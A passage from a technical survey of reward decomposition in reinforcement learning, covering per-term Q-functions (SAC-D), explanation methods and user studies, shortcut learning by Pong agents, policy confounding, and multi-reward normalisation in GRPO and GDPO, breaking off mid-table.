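The new policy is at least as good as the old ones, but it may not be optimal. A second theorem bounds how far it can fall short of the optimal policy, and the bound is tighter when the new weights are close to those of a task the agent has already learned to solve. In experiments on a series of navigation tasks and a simulated robot arm, the method clearly outperformed the alternatives.

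The guarantee applies to the weighted total, not to each term. If the coffee robot had stored its slow and medium policies, doubling the speed weight would make it switch to the medium pace. Its total would rise from 8 to 9, but it would start spilling coffee.

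## Separate value estimates for each reward term in Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) split the reward to find out why an agent is learning badly, whereas HRA splits it to make learning faster. Their method, developed at Sony AI, trains one policy on the whole reward while learning a component Q-function for each term.

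The demonstrations use two standard simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad without wasting fuel. Its reward has nine terms, including a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and for firing the engines, and shaping terms for position, speed and angle. In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and loses it for falling, effort and moving its head. A harder version adds obstacles such as pits.

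### Why component Q-functions add up

For a fixed policy, the Q-function of a weighted sum of reward terms is the weighted sum of the component Q-functions. The proof takes three lines. Let E be the average over everything that can happen after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ(w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)]

= w₁E[Σₜ γᵗr₁] + … + wₙE[Σₜ γᵗrₙ]

= w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

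The second line follows because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, and constant weights can move outside an average. Suppose half of the coffee robot's trips earn 6 for speed and −4 for spills, and the other half earn 4 and 0. The totals are 2 and 4, which average 3. Averaging each term first gives 5 and −2, which also add up to 3. This holds even though the faster trips are the ones with spills.

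Each term can be any function of the state and action, but the terms must be combined as a weighted sum. If the reward were instead the smaller of two terms, and a fair coin flip decided which term was 1 and which was 0, the reward would always be 0 even though each term averaged 0.5.

The averages also have to describe the same policy. HRA's greedy learners break this condition because each estimates value as if it will control the agent from the next step on.

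### From one critic to several

MacGlashan and colleagues give a recipe that suits many actor-critic methods:

1. Give the Q-network one output for each reward term instead of a single output.
2. Update each output by the method's usual rule, using only that term's reward.
3. Multiply the outputs by their weights, add them up, and use the total to improve the policy as before.

They applied it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous actions, and called the result SAC-D. SAC gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and SAC-D treats this bonus as one more reward term.

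The naive version did worse than SAC, partly because of how it applied SAC's guard against overestimates. A policy trained to maximize estimated value tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated, so SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate. The naive version took the lower estimate separately for each term. Suppose one network's estimates for two terms are 5 and 2, and the other's are 3 and 5. The totals are 7 and 8, so SAC would use 7. The naive version combines 3 and 2 into a total of 5, which neither network predicted. SAC-D instead takes both estimates, 5 and 2, from the network with the lower total.

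The other reason was that the outputs share most of their network. Each term's prediction error changes the shared parameters, so a very large error on one term can ruin the predictions for the rest. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) looks for an update that makes the smallest improvement across the terms as large as possible. In practice, it gave less weight to terms with very large errors.

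MacGlashan and colleagues compared the versions in eight simulated environments, using SAC's published settings throughout. The speeds below are for the harder Bipedal Walker.

| Version | Lower estimate chosen by | Performance | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Single total | Baseline | 174 |
| SAC-D, naive | Each term | Clearly worse overall | Not given |
| SAC-D | Total | Similar in most environments, much worse in Ant | 142 |
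| SAC-D with CAGrad | Total | Slightly better overall, with more varied scores | 26 |

In Ant, the agent controls a four-legged robot that seldom fails badly enough to end an episode, even before training. The networks therefore have few examples of early endings and make large errors on them. Splitting the reward makes these errors worse. Suppose an early ending removes an expected 50 points of forward progress and 20 points of control costs. A single prediction of the total is off by 30, for a squared error of 900. Two separate predictions are off by 50 and 20, for a combined squared error of 2,900. When the researchers removed early endings from Ant, the gap between SAC and SAC-D shrank considerably.

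CAGrad's best result was on the harder Bipedal Walker, where it clearly beat SAC. MacGlashan and colleagues don't claim that splitting the reward generally improves performance. The extra computation makes training almost seven times slower.

### Which term decides

A large component value does not mean that a term matters to the agent's choice. Suppose a walking robot can choose between two actions:

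| Reward term | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | 10 | 10 |
| Moving forward | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | **12** |

The robot chooses B because of the smaller forward term, without which the two actions would tie. The upright term supplies most of the total but doesn't affect this choice, since the robot would still choose B without it.

Ideally, the influence of a term would be the difference between the best policy's action and the action of the best policy trained without that term. That would require training a new policy for every term, so MacGlashan and colleagues compare a single small step of policy improvement instead:

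influence of term i = λ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, Q₋ᵢ is the total without term i, and λ is the step size. The two totals differ only by wᵢQᵢ, so the formula reduces to λ‖wᵢ∇Qᵢ(s, a)‖, the step size times the steepness of the term's weighted value. If A and B in the table were the two ends of a motor's range, and the values changed evenly between them, the slopes would be 0 for the upright term and 1 for the forward term. Dividing each influence by their sum gives fractional influences of 0% and 100%.

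Unlike a reward log, the metric can show the effect of a penalty that the agent never incurs. In one run on the harder Bipedal Walker, the forward term dominated most decisions, but the failure term dominated when the robot was about to fall into a pit and again when it reached an obstacle it could not pass. The robot stood still at the obstacle rather than risk a fall.

In Lunar Lander, the shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) had reported a similar result in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They expected the crash penalty to matter most near the landing pad, but their agent's actions there depended mainly on the shaping terms for speed and distance. This suggests a problem, because a correct potential-based shaping term has a component Q-function of −Φ(s), which is the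 same for every action, so its influence should be zero. Either these shaping terms lack that form, and may change which policy is best, or the networks' estimates of their values are wrong.

Because the metric uses a slope, it describes only small changes to the current action. It would assign almost no influence to a crash penalty that is flat near the current thrust but rises steeply at half that thrust, even though the penalty rules out a large part of the thrust range.

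### Three faults in training

MacGlashan and colleagues found the first fault by comparing each component Q-function's predictions with the rewards the Lunar Lander agent later collected. Most predictions matched, but the landing-bonus prediction levelled off after touchdown while the true value kept rising. The simulator waits many steps before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 100 has a discounted value of 82 when it is 20 steps away and 99 when it is one step away, but a network that receives the same observation both times must predict the same value.

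The researchers added an observation channel for the time since the craft stopped moving. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the typical prediction error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation with the true values rose from 0.52 to 0.996. They tested only the predictions, using landings by a policy trained without the new channel, so the result does not show that the craft landed better. Without separate value estimates, they would have found it hard to trace the fault to a missing channel.

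The second fault was a sign error. A crash can only cost points, yet the predicted value of the crash term drifted above zero after the agent had learned to land. The researchers capped the term's learning target at zero:

target = min(0, r + γQ(s′, a′))

They also added a loss term that penalised positive predictions. The values then stayed negative, as they should, but the policy performed no better. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found a more serious case in a version of HRA trained on Lunar Lander, which predicted huge positive values for the speed penalty. The optimiser had produced small positive errors early in training, and the learners then amplified them by using their own estimates as targets. A single estimate of the total value could have hidden either problem, because positive totals are normal.

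The third fault kept the robot in the harder Bipedal Walker from exploring. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it learns about the failure penalty long before it learns that walking is rewarded. Early in training, the failure term had much more influence than the forward term. The robot stood still, and the predicted value of moving forward was close to zero, consistent with the robot continuing to stand still.

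The researchers therefore started the failure term's weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1. Over the first 200,000 training updates, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress than those trained with a constant weight. The schedule ended with the original reward, so it changed how the robot explored but not its eventual goal. SAC-D eventually learned a good policy without the schedule too, so the schedule mainly sped up learning.

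### Old values under new weights

As with successor features, a designer can change the weights and immediately recalculate the current policy's total value, but the result does not predict what the agent will do after more training. For example, if the designer doubles the speed weight for the slow-moving coffee robot, the recalculated values still predict no spills, although retraining would make the robot speed up and spill.

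The same problem arises when a designer removes a term. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes agents that learn component Q-functions and can leave chosen terms out of the total when they act. A designer can change which terms are left out after training, but the paper points out that this isn't the same as training without them. The remaining Q-functions still estimate future reward for an agent that behaves as it did in training. For the same reason, a low influence score does not prove that a term can be deleted safely.

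*SLAC* (2025) trains a robot whose action has several dimensions, each controlling one thing, such as the position of the base. To limit how far the reward terms affect each other, it uses random movements to estimate which terms depend on which dimensions. A navigation term, for example, is linked only to the dimension that moves the base. This makes the terms' effects more separate, as long as the estimated links are right.

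### Separate critics for walking and reaching

Recent robotics work uses the same idea with PPO, a policy-gradient method that estimates the value of states rather than of actions. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trains a legged robot with an arm using separate critics for locomotion, manipulation and the timing of its footsteps. *APEX* (2025) uses one critic for imitating a recorded expert and another for completing the task, and reports that this makes the result less sensitive to the reward weights.

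*Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) calculates a separate advantage for each of three reward groups and takes their weighted sum. If the critics were exact, this sum would equal the advantage of the weighted reward, by the same proof as for Q-functions, and the policy update would not change. Any benefit must therefore come from better estimates or from further processing of the advantages. The 2025 system for legged robots with arms normalises each group's advantages before adding them. Multiplying every locomotion reward by 10 then has little effect, which makes tuning easier, but an auditor can no longer read the balance between groups from the reward weights.

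The benefit of separate critics is uncertain. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) compares a humanoid trained with two critics to one trained with a single critic. The two-critic humanoid reached targets 3.5 times faster, and 65.2% of its reaches passed a validity check, against 53.8% for the single-critic humanoid. However, each result comes from one training run, and the runs also differed in update rule, curriculum, finger control and reward weights. The paper concludes that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the critics.

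An auditor can also learn less from these critics than from SAC-D's. Their values depend only on the state, so they have no gradient with respect to the action and the influence metric does not apply. MacGlashan and colleagues add that value estimates are a weaker guide to a policy's decisions when the policy is trained on the returns it actually collects.

### Explaining one choice over another

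Component Q-functions can also help people who did not design the agent. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, introduced the reward difference explanation, which subtracts the component values of one action from those of another. These invented numbers compare two actions in Lunar Lander:

| Reward term | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
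|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −3 | −8 | +5 |
| Distance to pad | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| Crash | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Fuel | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Angle | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | −1 | −4 | **+3** |

A reward with many terms produces a long list of advantages and disadvantages, so Erwig and colleagues also defined a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of firing the engine add up to 6. The advantage in speed is 5, which is too small on its own, but the advantages in speed and distance add up to 8. The minimal sufficient explanation is that the craft fires its engine to slow down and get closer to the pad.

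Erwig and colleagues tested this on a grid with eight fruits and random lightning, using one reward term for each fruit and one for lightning. In one state, the agent preferred moving right to moving up because three fruits gave an advantage of 0.22, which outweighed total disadvantages of 0.20. For most pairs of actions, the advantage from a single term was enough to outweigh the disadvantages.

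An explanation is reliable only if the value estimates it uses are accurate. Juozapaitis and colleagues used learners that all assume the agent will next take the action with the highest total value. They proved that every component Q-function converges to the correct one for the best policy when the values are stored in tables, but there is no such guarantee with neural networks.

### What people learned from the bars

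In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations on 124 people with no background in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four objects to attack. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. The second also saw bars for the agent's six component values. The third saw saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affected those values, and the fourth saw both the bars and the maps.

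At the end, the participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). With the groups pooled, people who had seen the bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), and the effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The explanations did not make people steadily better at predicting the agent's next move, and no group's accuracy improved over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants complained of too much information. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

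The bars did help people find a fault. They often showed a large expected penalty for damaging the agent's own side, even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. The agent had learned by Sarsa while making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units. The random moves stopped after training, but the value estimates still included the penalties for them. The estimates were therefore wrong for the policy people were watching, though they may have been reasonable for the exploring policy.

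Septon and colleagues asked people to work out the priorities of different agents, such as whether a car cared more about speed or about keeping to the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 participants remained for a driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Some saw component values for selected moments, and others saw short videos. In both games, people who saw the component values identified the priorities significantly more often. Showing decisive moments instead of typical ones helped only people who watched videos of Ms. Pac-Man.

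The Ms. Pac-Man agents also show why the reward code is a poor guide to an agent's priorities. One agent received 1 point for an ordinary pellet and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it concentrated on pellets because the maze has so many of them.

These results probably overstate how much the bars help in practice. Septon and colleagues suggest that the method may have suited the question too well, since the bars show something close to the answer. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also used the Q-values, along with the agents' behaviour, to decide which answers were correct. Participants' confidence hardly reflected their better performance, and in the driving game neither confidence nor satisfaction differed between the groups, so people may not realise when an explanation has helped them.

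### When the reward will arrive

A component value shows which kind of reward the agent expects but not when. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 now and a reward of 10 at the next step both have a value of 9. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits the value by time step as well as by term. The method learns the value of the first step, the first two steps, the first three and so on, then subtracts each value from the next. If the first two steps have a value of 5 and the first three have a value of 13.1, the expected reward at the third step is 8.1/0.9² = 10. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) describes a related approach in which the agent predicts its next several rewards instead of one total.

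Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a simulated taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions show the taxi collecting its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finishing around step 10, with some risk of running out of fuel at the end. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and collect the passenger from about step 18. The predictions therefore show the fuel level at which the policy switches to refueling first. The researchers suggest that a designer who dislikes the risk at 10 units could use the predictions to adjust the penalty for running out.

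The predicted probabilities were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001. The largest errors were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, but up to 0.78 for actions it rejected. Explaining why the taxi did not go east requires predictions for a rejected action, so such explanations could occasionally be badly wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn these numbers into sentences. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model the component values of a robot arm choosing what to pick up. The robot chose a blue cube over a red one because the blue cube's advantage of 0.54 for colour outweighed its disadvantage of 0.23 for shape. When asked about the choice, the language model answered that the blue cube was a better match for colour.

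*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process, using five language-model agents to answer questions about a trained controller. Kim, Chen and colleagues tested the system on a set of connected water tanks. When a user asks about the expected reward of an action, one agent rewrites the reward function to return each term separately, and another checks the code. The system then runs a simulation and reports each term's reward over time. It chose the right explanation tool for 96.7% of questions, though this figure does not measure whether the explanations were correct.

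The approach needs only the reward code and a simulator, so it works on a policy trained with a single total reward. But it measures what happens in the simulation, which may differ from what the agent's own Q-function predicts. For example, it could show that the agent in Anderson and colleagues' game never attacks its own side, without revealing that the agent's Q-function wrongly predicts it will.

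## The Pong agents that watched the opponent instead of the ball

Component Q-functions show which rewards an agent expects, but not which observation channels its decisions depend on. Even an agent that acts correctly may rely on a shortcut, an input that only happens to predict the right action. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose decisions people can trace to named channels. One of these agents revealed a shortcut in the Atari game Pong. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21.

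### From the screen to a decision tree

The agents are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. They adapt an idea from image classification, the concept bottleneck, in which a model first converts an image into concepts that people can name, such as an object's colour or position, and then decides from those concepts alone. A SCoBot works in stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as class, size, colour, and current and previous position.
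2. A fixed set of functions computes relations, such as the speed of an object or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network, trained with PPO, chooses an action from these numbers.
4. After training, an algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that imitates the network's choices.

Each number given to the network or the tree is a named observation channel. In a skiing game, for example, one tree steered right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels.

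Designers can guide a SCoBot by deleting observation channels. They can also add any relation, multiplied by a weight, to the reward, so the same list of relations can supply both observation channels and reward terms.

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with ordinary deep agents, which receive only pixels, on nine Atari games. Each agent trained on 20 million frames, and the scores are averages over three training runs:

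| Game | Deep agent | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | **5,080** | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | **137** |
| Boxing | 90 | **97** | 69 |
| Freeway | **33.6** | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | **4,050** |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | **17.5** |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | **2,411** |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | **−6,530** |
| Tennis | −0.9 | **2.4** | 0.0 |

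Guided SCoBots beat the deep agents on seven games. They did worse in Boxing, perhaps because the designers had deleted the fighters' previous positions, which carry information about movement. Skiing gives its large reward for passing between flags only at the end of a run, so the researchers added reward terms for approaching the flags and for speed. With these terms, the guided version did better than the unguided one.

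The deep agents were a weak baseline. The same algorithm scored 13,297 in Kangaroo with an older version of the environment and different training settings. The comparison shows that named channels don't necessarily make an agent worse, but it doesn't show that SCoBots would beat a well-tuned deep agent.

### The tree that ignored the ball

The unguided SCoBot won at Pong by about 17 points, but its decision tree moved the paddle according to the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

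Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and measured a correlation of 0.996 between them. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle therefore also lines up with the ball. The paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

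To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it play as before. SCoBots and deep agents trained on the original game both fell to the level of random play. Agents trained on pixels had the same weakness, so the named channels had exposed the shortcut rather than caused it.

Removing the opponent might confuse even an agent that normally watches the ball, because the input is unfamiliar. A second variation, Lazy Enemy, keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still after hitting the ball until the agent returns the shot. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that a PPO agent's score fell from 16.0 on the original game to −12.6 on this version. An agent trained on Lazy Enemy from the start reached 18.1, so the variation is no harder to learn. Human players did poorly on both versions, but their average hardly changed, from −13.7 to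 −12.2.

The shortcut had gone unnoticed partly because of importance maps, also called saliency maps. For the deep Pong agents, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of agents playing properly. But the maps show only which pixels matter to an agent, not how it uses them. The ball may have mattered because the agents used its horizontal position to time their movements, for example, while using the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height.

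*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked the attention of ten agents during training on each of three custom versions of Pong. Their attention moved from the displayed scores to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own, and play improved around the time of the last shift. This order also doesn't show whether an agent tracks the ball or copies the opponent, because either kind of agent could develop this way.

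### Deleting a channel and deleting its information

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training a new agent. The new agent played the original game as well as before and could also play against an invisible opponent. It won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach, and it didn't need to know where the opponent was to do this.

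As with Isaac Lab's observation groups, this edit requires one change to a list, but its effect depends on what the remaining channels contain. If the designers had deleted only the distance between the paddles and kept the height of each, a neural network could have recovered the distance with one subtraction.

In an experiment on all nine games, the researchers removed every relation and left only the objects' own properties. The neural versions of SCoBots did noticeably worse on one game, Seaquest, while the decision trees did worse on six.

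The trees were affected more because each test in a tree compares one channel with one fixed number. Suppose a ball and a paddle can each be at eight heights. With a channel for the signed distance between them, a tree can determine whether the ball is higher with one test, which checks whether the distance is greater than zero. With only the two heights, it needs at least 14 tests to cover every case, and a real screen has many more heights. Deleting a relation can therefore change a tree's behavior while barely affecting a neural network's.

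Deleting the whole object removes its position and every relation that involves it, but other objects may still carry the same information. In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle can still be predicted from the height of the ball. This does no harm, because the agent should be watching the ball. But if the designers had wanted to stop an agent from using the ball, deleting it would have achieved little, because the opponent's paddle would have supplied almost the same information.

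### The same game without the shortcut

Some agents avoid the shortcut even when they can see the opponent. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents each object's position relative to an anchor, usually the player's own character:

relative position = object's position − anchor's position

If the ball is at height 90 and the paddle at 80, the relative height is 10, as it would be for heights of 50 and 40. The agent does not have to learn the same response separately for each part of the screen. The researchers trained agents on ordinary Pong and then hid the opponent:

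| Agent | Original game | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, absolute positions | 18 | −19 |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 18 | −20 |
| Simple network, relative positions | 18 | **18** |
| Transformer, relative positions | 13 | **14** |
| Deep agent, pixels | 17 | **17** |

(A transformer is the type of network used in most language models.)

Relative positions seem to have prevented the shortcut here, but they cannot be a complete solution. SCoBots also had channels for the distances between objects, and the Pong tree used the distance between the paddles.

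The result for the deep agent conflicts with the earlier finding that deep agents collapse without a visible opponent. Both groups trained their agents with PPO, but Derstroff and colleagues used twice as many frames and a different implementation, and either difference might explain the conflict. An auditor therefore has to test each agent, because a shortcut found in one may not exist in another trained on the same game.

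The object-based agents in both studies also had an advantage over a robot with a camera, because their object lists came from OCAtari, software that reads positions from the game's memory almost without error. To imitate a worse extractor, Delfosse and colleagues made it miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors, typically about 3 pixels, to the positions. The neural SCoBots still learned about as well on every game except Kangaroo. The paper does not report this test for the decision trees, the version that people can read. The object list also leaves out some things a player needs to know, such as the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man.

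### Easier games and lower scores

After the Pong result, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) investigated how many other Atari agents rely on shortcuts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, they used an expanded version of HackAtari with more than 224 variations on over 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Lazy Enemy, for example, it keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position while the ball travels towards the agent. *JAXtari* (2026) instead rebuilds Atari games from scratch so researchers can edit the rules directly.

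Most of the variations make a game easier. A lower score on a harder version is weak evidence of shortcuts, because even an agent that had learned the task properly might do worse. To check that people could cope with the changes, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 participants online (134 according to another passage of the paper) and assigned each to one of 15 games. The participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then a variation for 15 minutes each.

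Average human scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Deep agents trained for 200 million frames did much worse on most of the variations. On Lazy Enemy, DQN fell from 19 to −15 and PPO from 18 to −15. IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed for training on many machines at once, fell only from 9 to 6, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 when all the cars stopped.

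SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, 20%, and their decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. This is partly because object-based agents receive positions instead of raw pixels, so a change of colour barely affects them. Their scores still fell sharply on most changes to the rules. Named channels can rule out a shortcut based on a pixel's colour, but the opponent's paddle in Pong is a reasonable object to name, and a readable agent can use it as a shortcut until someone reads the tree, notices the problem and edits the list.

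A large drop in score does not always mean the agent learned a shortcut. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. When HackAtari removed the monkeys and other dangers, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. In the 2024 study, PPO scored 0 even when it trained on the safe version, probably because it never reached a reward by chance. The problem is the reward and exploration, not a misleading observation channel. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward term for approaching the joey, and their guided SCoBot then completed the level.

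### Correlations that the agent creates

In Pong, the correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball comes from the game's programming. An agent's own habits can also create correlations. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the example of a corridor with locations numbered 0 to 6, a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent observes its location and whether it has the key. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 with each step.

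During training, the agent always starts at location 2. The best policy is to go left for the key and then right to the door. Once the agent follows this policy, it never reaches location 3 or beyond without the key. Its location then reveals whether it has the key, so the network can ignore the key channel. If someone starts the agent at location 6 without the key, it goes straight to the door and earns nothing. An auditor who saw the key channel in the list of observation channels might wrongly assume that the agent uses it.

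The formal definition compares arriving in a situation with being placed in it. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent's network uses. A policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if a similar inequality holds for the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward when the agent reaches the situation by following its policy. On the right, "do" means that someone sets the variables in Φ directly, so everything outside Φ can take any possible value.

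If Φ contains only the location, moving right to the door earns 1 on the left side, ignoring the step cost, because the agent always arrives with the key. On the right side, the same move could earn 1 or 0. If Φ contains both the location and the key, the two sides are equal and there is no confounding.

Suau and colleagues tested agents in three small mazes, including an earlier version of this corridor in which the agent had to remember whether it had picked up the key. Each agent trained on its usual route, and the researchers regularly tested it in situations that forced it off that route. PPO agents improved on these tests at first, then got worse as they settled into a habit.

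DQN avoided this problem when it stored enough past experience, because it kept training on the varied routes it had tried early on. With 100,000 stored steps it kept passing the tests, but with 10,000 it lost the early experience and its performance fell. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones protected it in one maze, but random actions were not enough in the corridor.

The later paper finds that using the advantage also helps. Suau proves that the advantage's size is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of a particular state and action given what the network can distinguish. Suppose a network can distinguish only locations, and 98% of the time at location 6 the agent has the key and moves right. The factor for this common case is 0.02, so the case has little influence on the policy. For a rare visit without the key, the factor is close to 1. In three simple environments,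 agents trained on Q-values failed when they were off their usual routes, while agents trained on advantages coped well.

This protection is incomplete, since PPO normally trains on advantages and still failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau finds that training batch size and the way the algorithm rescales advantages can also affect which channels an agent learns to use.

### Testing channels with random actions

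Correlations are a poor guide for designers who want to delete misleading channels before training. Suppose the time of day affects both a robot's actions and its light sensor's reading. The reading then correlates with the actions, even though those actions don't affect it. The correlation disappears if the robot acts at random.

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, turn this into a procedure called Interventional Boundary Discovery:

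1. Run 80 episodes of 200 steps with a simple policy that moves the agent in regular waves.
2. Run another 80 episodes from the same distribution of starting positions, with every action chosen at random.
3. For each channel, measure its average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps in every episode.
4. Keep the channels whose changes differ significantly between the two sets of episodes, after a correction for the number of tests.

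The whole procedure takes 32,000 steps. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the remaining channels.

The researchers tested it on six simulated control tasks to which they had added 6, 50 or 100 irrelevant channels. Some imitated the statistics of real joint readings, and others drifted as the episode progressed. In 11 of the 12 combinations tested, the agent did about as well as one that received only the real channels.

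The difference was especially large for a robot arm that had to reach a small target, where the agent received six real channels and 50 irrelevant ones. The agent scored 12 with all 56 channels, and also 12 when channels were chosen by their statistical association with the actions. It scored 929 with the new procedure and 925 with the real channels alone.

In another test, a hidden cause influenced both the actions and 12 irrelevant channels, as the time of day does in the light-sensor example. Selecting channels by statistical association gave an F1 score of 0.40, compared with 0.95 for the new procedure.

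The procedure finds the channels an agent can affect, which are not always the ones it needs. A driver cannot change a traffic light, so the test would discard it even though the driver has to obey it. The test would probably keep the opponent's paddle in Pong, because the paddle follows a ball that the agent hits. In the corridor, the agent's actions change both its location and whether it has the key, so the test would keep both channels, but the agent could still learn to ignore the key. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan leave to future work the irrelevant channels that depend on the agent's policy. They also note that random actions are easy to use in a simulator but require safety precautions on a real robot.

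## Several rewards at once in language model training

Language models often train on several reward terms at once. A mathematics answer might earn one point for being correct and another for being short. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a popular training algorithm can blur the distinction between separately written terms when it turns scores into advantages.

### How GRPO compares answers

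The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It has no critic. Instead, the model writes a group of several answers to each question, the reward function scores them, and each answer's advantage is

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

With several reward terms, the usual practice is to add them up first. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. GDPO, the method from NVIDIA that gives the paper its title, normalises each term separately and then adds the results:

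| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | **−1.41, 1.41** |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

For totals of 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so GRPO's advantages are ±1/1.41, or ±0.71. An answer that wins on both terms gets no more credit than one that wins on a single term. Under GDPO, the better answer gets 0.71 for each term it wins, or 1.41 if it wins both. When the answers tie on a term, that term contributes nothing.

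GDPO then normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more terms does not make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge. Separate normalisation is slightly older than GDPO. Wang and colleagues note that BNPO, a method from 2025, also normalised each yes-or-no reward before averaging.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO gives any two answers in a group the same advantage if their total rewards are equal. If correctness and formatting have equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer therefore gets the same advantage as a wrong but well-formatted one. This may not be a fault, because a designer who sets equal weights has declared the two answers equally good.

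GDPO does not always tell such answers apart either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and they write that GDPO produces non-zero advantages. The advantages are non-zero on each term, but they have opposite signs and equal sizes, so they sum to zero when the terms are weighted equally.

### Tool calls, mathematics and code

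In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, to call software tools. The format term was 0 or 1. The correctness term ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and parameters matched the right ones. These are averages over five runs:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
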